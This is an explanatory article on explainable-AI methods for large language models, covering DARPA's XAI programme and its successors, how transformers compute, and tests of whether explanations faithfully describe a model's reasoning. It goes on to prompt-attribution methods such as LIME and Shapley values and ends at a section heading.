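# Explainable AI methods for large language models and the faithfulness of their explanations

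## DARPA's explainable AI programme and the arrival of large language models

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the set of techniques that tell a person why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. People need these techniques because the finished system contains no readable statement of how it works. Engineers choose its structure and training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical parameters. A radiologist or drone operator who relies on the system can see its inputs and outputs, but very little of the process that connects them.

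Older AI programs drew logical inferences one at a time, and the trace of those steps could be used to build an explanation. Even so, Gunning and Aha point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings often failed to give users what they needed. Neural networks leave only a trace of arithmetic. Much of the current vocabulary for explaining it comes from a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran from 2017 to 2021. Its teams worked mostly on image classifiers and game-playing agents, whereas the systems people now most want explained are language models.

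An explanation from any of these systems is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its output. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017.

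The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Unexplainable" might become "un", "explain" and "able". The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, and for each token it stores a vector, which in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about a dozen in a small model and a hundred or more in some large ones. Each layer performs two operations and adds the result of each to the vector already there. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position $i$ the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

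$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. Position $i$ then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The sum stops at $i$ because the model may draw only on text up to that point. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a large weight from "it" to "trophy" would carry information about the trophy to the position of the pronoun. Each layer runs many such computations side by side, and researchers call each one an attention head.

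The second operation, the feed-forward network, works on every position separately. It multiplies the vector out into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and multiplies the list back down to the original size. People usually call the entries of that longer list the language model's neurons.

A model's weights are the numbers fixed by training, while its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each text it processes. In a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 640 million numbers in the layer outputs alone, not counting neurons or attention weights. An account of the model's internal mechanism has to reduce these activations to something a person can read.

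At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix, which gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. Suppose only three tokens have any real chance of being chosen, with logits of 5, 4 and 2. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. At $T = 0.5$ the first token's probability rises to 88 per cent. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

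### What DARPA set out to build

DARPA launched the XAI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation as well as on computer science. The explanations were meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue, rather than the engineers who built it.

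In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders in August 2016, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), listed questions that a user should be able to ask a system. The first two are "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" Later questions include when the system succeeds or fails, when the user can trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two concern a single decision. A user could collect many good explanations of single decisions and still be unable to answer the other questions, which concern the system as a whole.

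Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation. Gunning expected each development team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. Some teams worked on data analytics (classifying events in video, images and text), some on autonomy (the decisions of simulated vehicles and game-playing agents), and three on both. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

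The programme assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with decision trees easier to explain but less accurate than deep neural networks. Gunning and Aha illustrated this with a graph that plots no data, and they called it notional. DARPA funded three strategies for making models more explainable without giving up performance.

**Deep explanation** modifies or adds to a neural network so that people can recognise what its internal parts represent. The team at Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, built a system that answered questions about images and matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, much as the Network Dissection method does. The system could then translate neural activity into a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". That sentence is faithful only if those neurons drove the answer, which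 labelling them does not establish. Gunning and Aha also counted a looser approach as deep explanation, in which a second network learns to write explanations, much as networks learn to caption images, without identifying the features the first network used. This approach does not guarantee that the text matches how the first network reached its answer.

**Interpretable models** replace the opaque network with a model that a person can read. A Bayesian rule list, for instance, is a learned sequence of if-then rules, each with a probability. A list for predicting stroke might first give the risk for patients over 75 with high blood pressure, then the risk for other patients who have had a previous stroke. The first rule that fits a patient determines the predicted risk. The explanation always matches the model because the list is both. It is hard to find such a list that performs well on raw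 images or free text.

**Model induction** means experimenting on a model without changing it, then fitting a simpler model to the results. DARPA's usual example was LIME, which alters an input many times and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Charles River Analytics, a research company, took a causal approach with a system called CAMEL. CAMEL located concepts meaningful to people in a network's internal representation, systematically included or removed them, and learned a causal model of how each affected the output.

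### How the programme tested its explanations

Each team ran experiments in which people did a task with the system's help. Gunning and Aha list four conditions. In one, the explainable system gave no explanations; in another, it explained every decision; and in a third, it gave partial explanations so that evaluators could see which parts mattered. The control condition used a state-of-the-art system that could not explain its decisions. The design is sensible because comparing the explainable system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing the version without explanations to the control shows whether explainability reduced performance.

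The teams measured the machine-learning model's performance, and the framework also called for checking features of the explanations against criteria of "goodness" that the psychology team had drawn from philosophy of science and psychology. The remaining measures concerned the user's satisfaction, task performance, appropriate trust, and the quality of the user's mental model, meaning their working idea of how the system behaves. These measures included user ratings of the explanations' "accuracy", but users had no way to check an explanation against the model's computation, so a high rating shows little more than that the explanation was plausible. The mental-model measure came closest to testing faithfulness because it included whether users could predict the system's behaviour in new situations. A false explanation would usually, but not always, lead them to make wrong predictions.

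By July 2021 the studies had involved 12,700 participants, according to Turek's DARPA slides, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. That is a large body of evidence for a field that often doesn't test its methods on people at all, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers found when they reviewed more than 18,000 papers.

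Turek's takeaways are short and come without effect sizes:

- Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter.
- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and they were particularly valuable for edge cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could hurt performance.
- The measures could change over time.
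- Letting users advise the system, for instance by giving a self-driving car textual rules, raised trust significantly beyond what explanations alone achieved.

The preference for explanations is the least informative of these findings, since people may well prefer a system whose explanations are wrong. The result about errors matters more. When the system is right, users do fine by accepting its answer, and an explanation only adds reading time. When it is wrong, an explanation can reveal that it relied on the wrong part of the image, so the user can overrule it. But this presumably works only if the explanation reflects what the system did, since a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer would make users more likely to accept it.

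One study in Turek's slides distinguishes understanding a model from knowing the right answer. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples from the training data, chosen to teach them how an algorithm decided whether a chest image showed a collapsed lung. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's output better than the condition itself.

### What went wrong

Two of the teams wrote candidly about their difficulties. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), from Oregon State University, describes an experiment with 124 people and a simple strategy game in which an agent chose which of four quadrants to attack. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that the agent's decision depended on. Another saw bars showing the rewards that the agent predicted for each move, a third saw both, and a fourth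 saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. Participants also tried to predict each of 14 decisions by the agent. Their success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and there was no evidence that any group improved with practice.

The team suspected that people could not form a coherent model of an agent that had no coherent model of its own. So they built an agent that planned ahead with an explicit search tree, and they showed users the tree. The eleven participants who saw the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the eleven who did not, though these groups were small. Changing the procedure around the explanation produced a better-supported improvement. Dodge and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review, in which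 the user commits to a prediction, sees what happened, and then works out why. With the same explanations on screen, people who followed this routine found more of the agent's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms.

The Charles River team had a more basic problem, described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). They trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar and watched it dodge enemies by turning down side streets at the last moment. They wanted to produce explanations like "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going", but could not get sensible ones. After much debugging they began to suspect the agent, so they tried removing enemies, marking patches of the board as already visited, and moving the player. The score collapsed every time. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar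 situations and had no general rule about enemies.

Druce and colleagues call such actions "fundamentally unexplainable", which seems a little strong. "It memorised what to do in this state" is a faithful explanation, though it doesn't help the user predict what the agent will do elsewhere. More worryingly, the researchers had watched the agent and thought they saw strategy. They could easily have written a plausible account of its behaviour, and it would have been false.

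The team got better results in its last study, in which participants played a StarCraft II scenario and could choose when to hand control to an AI helper. CAMEL's explanations improved participants' mental models and scores, and the team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. Participants had started with "impressively wrong" ideas of how the helper worked, many probably carried over from commercial games.

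### What language models changed

Explaining an image classifier's output means explaining a single number, such as the score for "bicycle". A language model's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each drawn from its own probability distribution, and the model could have expressed the same content in many other ways. Anyone explaining the answer must first choose whether to explain the logit of one decisive token, the joint probability of the whole answer, or the answer's meaning, which also requires a tool for comparing meanings. Different choices can give different explanations of the same answer.

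Sampling adds noise. With the three logits above and a temperature of 1, two runs on an identical prompt would begin with different tokens about 43 per cent of the time, and one different early token can change the rest of the answer. So a researcher who deletes a sentence from a prompt and gets a new answer cannot yet conclude that the sentence mattered. The researcher can instead compare probabilities directly or run each version many times, though repeated runs cost money.

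Prompts have grown too. The direct way to measure what each part of an input contributes is to remove parts and see how the output changes, but the number of possible combinations doubles with every part added. A 20-word prompt has about a million subsets and a 1,000-token prompt has roughly $10^{301}$, so every practical method samples a tiny fraction of them or works with larger pieces of text.

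Limited access to the models is another problem. The XAI teams trained their own models or had full access to them. The companies with the strongest language models mostly keep the weights private and offer an interface that returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. An outside researcher can vary the input to such a model and study its output, but cannot read its activations.

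The most visible change is how easily users can get an explanation. The XAI teams spent years building interfaces to deliver explanations, whereas a user of a language model can type "Why did you do that?" and get a fluent reply in seconds. Users can get answers to all of Gunning's questions this way. But the model generates the reply as it does any other text, by producing one likely token after another, and nothing in that process requires the reply to describe the computation behind the earlier answer. The same is true of the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, although the answer at least comes after this text and can depend on it. Language models have made plausible explanations easy to produce, and DARPA's measures of user satisfaction would be a poor way to detect the unfaithful ones.

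The three strategies still describe most of the other methods in use, if loosely.

| DARPA strategy | Example from the programme | Counterparts for language models | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep explanation | Neurons matched to concepts | Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few recognisable features; circuits, which trace how components produce an answer | Weights and activations |
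| Interpretable models | Bayesian rule lists | Models trained to pass their decisions through named concepts; hybrids of networks and logical rules | Control over training |
| Model induction | LIME, CAMEL | Removing parts of the prompt; counterfactual prompts | Queries alone, for most methods |

A model's own account of its reasons fits none of these rows well. The closest earlier method uses a second network to write captions for the first, whereas here a single network does both jobs.

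### The successors: CLARA and AI Forge

DARPA returned to the subject in 2026 with two programmes that take quite different approaches. The first, CLARA, continues the work on interpretable models. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) defines the programme's goal, assurance, as "verifiability with strong explainability". The plan is to base machine learning on formal logic, so that a system produces an automatic proof with each conclusion. One model for this is DeepProbLog, which trains a neural network and a set of probabilistic rules together. In a standard demonstration, the network reads handwritten digits and the rules do arithmetic with them.

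CLARA's targets require systems to be fully verifiable, with an error rate no worse than the state of the art. Their proofs must be laid out in steps a person can follow, and the time to compute an answer may grow only polynomially with the amount of knowledge put in. Such a proof faithfully explains what the rules did, but not why the network took a smudged digit for a 7. How much of a system's behaviour it explains therefore depends on how far the logic extends into the learned parts.

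The earlier XAI programme judged explanations mainly by their effect on people, whereas CLARA's developers will judge them mostly by their logical form. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a bidder asked whether logical proofs would be enough to substantiate "strong explainability to humans", or whether teams should plan for the ethics approval that studies on people require. DARPA replied that it did not expect teams, other than the independent evaluators, to need such approval. A DARPA amendment (2026) set CLARA's anticipated start date as 22 June 2026.

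AI Forge deals with large commercial models directly. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. DARPA's announcement of 1 June 2026, *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 research challenges in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. University teams are to use computing power and models from the leading AI companies, which may ease the problem of access. According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, projects have 12 months and first-round budgets were capped at $1.5 million. The page lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

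The programme's research guide, DARPA's *AI Forge*, contains five challenges on interpretability. One is to scale up causal methods. Many current techniques show only that a feature correlated with a decision, but an operator needs to know which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Another challenge concerns systems that fail only after a long series of interactions, where investigators must find the root cause without access to the model's internals. A third deals with agents, which are language models that plan, use tools and keep a memory, so the explanation must cover a sequence of actions instead of a token. Another is to evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery once they surpass the experts who would normally check their work.

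The remaining challenge is that explanation must be automated, because experts analysing one model at a time cannot keep up with the number and size of models in use. DARPA warns that automation alone risks "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and a dangerous degree of over-trust. It therefore wants automated explanations to be continuously verified, so that those that sound helpful do not become a means of deception or a new source of error. This verification needs a test of faithfulness that does not depend on how convincing readers find an explanation, and the XAI programme's measures did not include one.

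## What a faithful explanation is and how faithfulness is tested

Much of the research literature also fails to separate faithful explanations from plausible ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that most papers on explaining language software did not specify which they were measuring. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could lead the judge to rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction, whereas an unconvincing one would at least put the judge on guard.

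Asking people to rate explanations, as DARPA's teams did, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Raters don't know how the model reached its answer, so they can only compare the explanation with how a sensible person would have reached that answer. Comparing the explanation with words that human annotators marked as evidence has the same flaw. If a model judges film reviews by their punctuation, a faithful explanation will look silly to raters and match none of the marked words.

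Jacovi and Goldberg also distrust users' performance on a task as a test of faithfulness, although it seems more objective. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided.

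Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that an explanation short enough to read only approximates a much larger computation, so the two will always differ on some inputs. A critic can therefore refute any method by finding one such input, and many papers did this. Their argument is slightly too strong, since a short explanation can leave things out without being wrong about what it includes, but they are right that a single counterexample does not tell a user whether a method is good enough for the job. They suggest grading a method by model and task, or by region of the input space. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

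Grades require measurements, and researchers have developed four main families of test.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test starts with a text, the model's answer and the words that an explanation cites as important. The researcher runs the model on the full text $x$, on the text without the cited words $r$, and on the cited words alone, and each time records the probability $m$ of the original answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, defined two scores:

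$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a full review, 0.3 without the cited words and 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, a large drop in probability when the words are removed. Sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the cited words alone give nearly the same probability as the full review. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. When a method scores every word instead of picking a few, DeYoung and colleagues calculate each measure for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results.

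On film reviews, the words with the highest attention weights were the most plausible, in that they agreed best with the evidence people had marked. But they were less faithful than the words LIME chose, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129 against 0.187. On two of the seven datasets, LIME did best on both plausibility and faithfulness.

The main problem with deletion is that the shortened text is unlike anything in the model's training data. If "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is cut to "gorgeous seductive", the probability may change because the missing words mattered or because the model handles broken English badly. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare the cited words with 50 random sets of the same size. They keep only the words in each set and count how often the cited words preserve the answer better than the random ones do. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model,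 dataset and explanation method they tried, the cited words did worse than the random words more often than they did better, which raw deletion scores alone would not have revealed. Most of these failures came from a gradient method that gave its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

Replacing words with a blank token, known as masking, does not solve the problem either. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), masking is a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was not trained on masked text. When Basu and Chakraborty masked words in GPT-2's input, its attention explanations beat random words 13 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they deleted the words.

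A developer can also exploit the fact that the shortened texts are unnatural. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an add-on procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of gradient explanations from 0.03 to 0.73 on a set of yes-or-no questions, while the model's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.4. High deletion scores are therefore poor evidence of faithfulness when the model's developer had a reason to want them.

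An explanation of a language model's output may concern one token or the whole answer, and *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) requires the faithfulness test to re-score whichever one is being explained.

### Randomisation tests

A faithful explanation should depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps meet this requirement. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step, they recomputed the saliency map for the same image and measured how similar it was to the original map.

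The maps from plain gradients changed a great deal. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed even when the network retained nothing it had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. This explains why people found the maps convincing, since the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird".

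Some results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. With integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several layers. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became scrambled almost immediately.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map is the same for both networks, it cannot reflect anything the normally trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

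Passing these tests proves little. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random-number generator would pass, even though its explanations would be noise. Failing is more informative, but later work weakened that evidence too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, constructed images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, and the paper concluded that the test result depends on the task and data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result depends on how the weights are randomised.

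### Simulation tests

If an explanation describes what drives a model, it should help an observer, either a person or another model, to predict what the model will do. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use a standard definition:

$$\text{simulatability} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

The subtraction matters because observers can often guess a competent model's answer from the question alone. Normalized Simulatability Gain, a measure for models' self-explanations, is based on the same difference.

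Predictions are best tested on related inputs, because an explanation often reveals the answer it explains. Suppose a model rejects a job application and the explanation is that the applicant had no degree. A researcher adds a degree to the application, and observers predict the new decision. If 60 per cent of their predictions are right without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, simulatability is 0.25.

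A false explanation can pass this test too. Suppose the explanation cites the applicant's lack of a degree, but the model relied on age. If older applicants in the test set more often lack degrees, the explanation will still improve predictions. Only cases that break this pattern, such as older applicants with degrees, would expose the error, and someone has to think of including them. A faithful explanation can also fail the test, as with the Amidar agent that had memorised its moves.

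### Interventions on internal components

Some explanations make claims about the inside of the model, for example that a certain group of activations carries the information that a text is about Paris. A researcher can test this by replacing those activations with ones recorded from a text about Rome and checking whether the model's answer changes from "France" to "Italy". In principle this is the most direct of the four tests, because it changes the supposed cause itself and leaves the prompt alone.

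A changed output is weak evidence for an explanation, because disturbing almost any important part of a network changes the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) separates four findings that researchers often conflate: information is present in a component, a method attributes the output to that component, changing the component changes the output, and the model uses that information to produce the output. None of the first three establishes the fourth. A researcher also needs a matched control, such as an equally large change that carries none of the information being tested, and only the effect beyond that of the control counts as evidence. If there is no such effect, the claim is unproven but not refuted, because the model may use the information somewhere the researcher did not look.

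The same approach can score a whole circuit, the set of components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. However, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that ranking candidate circuits by these scores can put them in the wrong order when the ranking is checked against behaviour on new examples.

### What access the tests need

Weight randomisation and internal interventions require the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them on most commercial models. They can still run deletion and simulation tests, which do not require the weights.

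| Test | Least access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Queries that return the answer's probability | Three runs per explanation, and about 50 more for a random comparison |
| Weight randomisation | Weights | Recomputing every explanation for each randomised model |
| Simulation | Queries that return text | Observers, and new inputs that separate rival explanations |
| Internal intervention | Weights, and the ability to change activations during a run | One run per change, plus the controls |

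Even probabilities can be hard to get. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that probabilities are easily available when a model runs locally, rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. A researcher who receives only text can estimate the probability of a short answer by running the prompt repeatedly, but estimating it to within five percentage points can take about 400 runs for each version of the text. Access to the weights is not enough for the shuffled-label test, which requires retraining the model and is therefore infeasible for a large language model.

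A faithfulness test may only require querying the model, even when producing the explanation requires access to the model's internals, as it does for gradient and attention scores.

### Why tests disagree

Suppose a review calls the acting "superb" and the script "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for the model to answer "positive" with a probability of 0.9. An explanation that cites only "superb" correctly gets an excellent sufficiency score of about 0, because that word is enough to produce the answer. It also correctly gets a terrible comprehensiveness score of about 0, because the model would give the same answer without that word.

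Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is an artificial model with four input features. Rescaled to probabilities, the scores for two explanations of the same output are:

| Features cited | Full input | Without cited features | Only cited features | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
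|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 | **0.65** |
| Third and fourth | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | **0.95** | 0.70 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement cannot settle such cases, because a list of important features can mean that the output depended on those features, that they were enough to produce it, or that their scores predict how far the output will move when each one changes. Researchers must decide which meaning suits the explanation's use before they choose a test. US lenders, for instance, must tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal. An applicant who wants to know what to fix presumably needs reasons that the refusal depended on, which favours a test like comprehensiveness.

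This account is persuasive for disagreements between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but some disagreements arise between two versions of the same test. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models in two ways. One version deleted every word outside the top 20 per cent, and the other replaced those words with words from other examples to preserve the text's length. The clearest reversal came from Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With deletion, the words picked by attention beat random words 86.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for the gradient method. With replacement, attention fell to 42.6 per cent, worse than random, while the gradient method stayed at 83.4 per cent.

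Someone choosing between attention and gradients for that model could not treat this as a difference in what the explanation means, because both versions are meant to measure whether the cited words are enough. At least one version must be picking up a side effect of the altered text. Filling the gaps is not neutral either, since the borrowed words can carry signals of their own. However, this was the most extreme case. Switching versions moved five of the 28 comparisons for attention across the 55 per cent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

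On three of these models, they also checked whether explanations that matched human-marked evidence did better in the test. They detected no correlation, though with about 400 examples per model they could have missed a weak one.

Faithfulness tests of written reasoning also give unstable results. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three automatic classifiers applied to the same chains of thought. Some check only whether the reasoning mentions a hint in the prompt, while others check for signs that the answer depended on the hint. For a given model, the measured rate of faithfulness differed across classifiers by 2.6 to 30.6 percentage points, and the choice of classifier changed which model looked most faithful.

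Researchers can test faithfulness metrics on cases where the faithful explanation is known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. Zaman and Srivastava applied this idea to written explanations. They made one copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital, mainly by supplying the false fact in the prompt. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "Because Berlin is the capital" is therefore faithful only for the first copy.

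In a test of seven metrics on two models and four tasks, no metric beat chance in every trial. One metric replaces the chain of thought with dots and measures how much the answer's probability changes. On simple fact-checking, it identified the faithful explanation 82 per cent of the time for one model and 28 per cent for the other. The best metric, which rewords the chain of thought and checks whether the answer stays the same, significantly beat chance in five of eight trials.

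Simulatability scored under 8 per cent everywhere, partly because it gave each explanation an all-or-nothing score and counted a tie between the two explanations as a failure. Scores for four other metrics rose sharply when Zaman and Srivastava switched them from yes-or-no verdicts to changes in probability. The models also did not always adopt the false facts, especially in a task about capitals and other cities, so some of the supposedly faithful explanations may not have been faithful.

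## Scoring parts of the prompt by removing them

Removing parts of a prompt can produce an explanation as well as test one. Model induction, one of DARPA's three strategies, usually works this way for language models. The researcher makes many copies of a prompt with different parts deleted or masked, runs the model on each copy and records the output. The researcher then fits a simple formula to the results, which gives each part of the prompt an attribution.

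Suppose someone asks a model which state's law governs a contract, and the model answers "Illinois". The prompt contains three sentences. A and B both state, in different words, that Illinois law applies, and C gives the date of signing. The researcher runs all eight combinations of sentences:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "Illinois" |
|---|---|
| None, or only C | 0.1 |
| Exactly one of A and B, with or without C | 0.5 |
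| Both A and B, with or without C | 0.6 |

The simplest way to score the sentences is leave-one-out, which removes one at a time from the full prompt. Without A the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so A scores 0.1. B also scores 0.1, and C scores 0. These scores add up to only 0.2, even though A and B together raised the probability by 0.5. The total falls short because A and B are redundant, so when either is removed, the other still keeps the probability at 0.5.

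### Random removal and LIME

Redundancy shows up once several parts are missing at the same time. *RISE* (2018), which DARPA's programme partly funded, hides random regions of an image and runs the classifier on each altered copy. In the notation of *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of such methods, the score of region $i$ is the average output over the runs in which that region stays visible:

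$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1]$$

Here $M$ is the random mask and $x \odot M$ is the masked image. If we apply this to the contract and keep each sentence half the time, A and B score 0.55 and C scores 0.425. C's score is well above zero only because A or B is often present in the same runs, so these scores are useful for ranking parts but not for measuring how much each one added.

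LIME separates the contributions by regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a readable model that holds only in the neighbourhood of one input. Each altered copy becomes a list $z$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every part that remains. LIME then chooses weights $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\bigl(f(z_k) - w_0 - w \cdot z_k\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

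where $f(z_k)$ is the model's output on copy $k$. The factor $\pi$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and the last term pushes small weights to zero so that the explanation stays short. The weights that remain are the attributions.

LIME's scores can depend heavily on the choice of $\pi$. If all eight versions of the contract prompt count equally and there is no penalty, LIME gives A and B 0.25 each and C 0. If $\pi$ falls off so steeply that versions missing two or more sentences hardly count, the scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Users set $\pi$ by rule of thumb, so two people can run LIME on the same answer and get different explanations.

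The equal-weight fit also misses every value by 0.075, predicting 0.175 with neither A nor B, 0.425 with only one and 0.675 with both. A sum of separate contributions cannot represent B adding less when A is already there.

### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. If the parts of a prompt are the members and the output $v$ is the winnings, the score of part $i$ among $n$ parts is

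$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all parts, and $S$ runs over every combination that leaves out part $i$. The formula is equivalent to adding the parts in every possible order and averaging the change when part $i$ is added. In half of the orders, A comes before B and raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5. In the other half, B is already present, and A raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6. A's Shapley value is therefore (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25. B's is also 0.25, and C's is 0.

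These scores add up to 0.5, the gap between the empty prompt and the full one. This property is called efficiency. Two others are symmetry, where parts with identical effects get equal scores, and the null-player property, where a part with no effect gets zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that only one set of additive scores has the properties they wanted, and called their framework SHAP. Their estimator, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of $\pi$. These properties make the division of credit fair in a precise sense, but an impossibility theorem shows that scores of this kind can do no better than guessing on some questions about how a model behaves.

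The total that Shapley values divide depends on what replaces the missing text. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, explain a financial sentiment model's score of 0.94 for a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter. Their replacement is a bland sentence about a financial statement for the year, which scores −0.04. "Strong" gets a Shapley value of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which sum to the 0.98 gap between the two scores. If "weak" had replaced "strong", the gap would presumably have been larger.

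Whether 0.1 or 0.25 is the better score for A depends on the question. Leave-one-out measures what would happen if the contract had lacked sentence A, while Shapley values are better for finding all the text behind the answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) supports this, at least for short inputs. It compares the two approaches on six decision models, using 60 items about whether one sentence follows from another and 40 medical triage cases. Two Shapley estimators clearly beat leave-one-out on all three faithfulness measures, but the full audit needed more than 1,000 runs per input.

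### Cutting the number of runs

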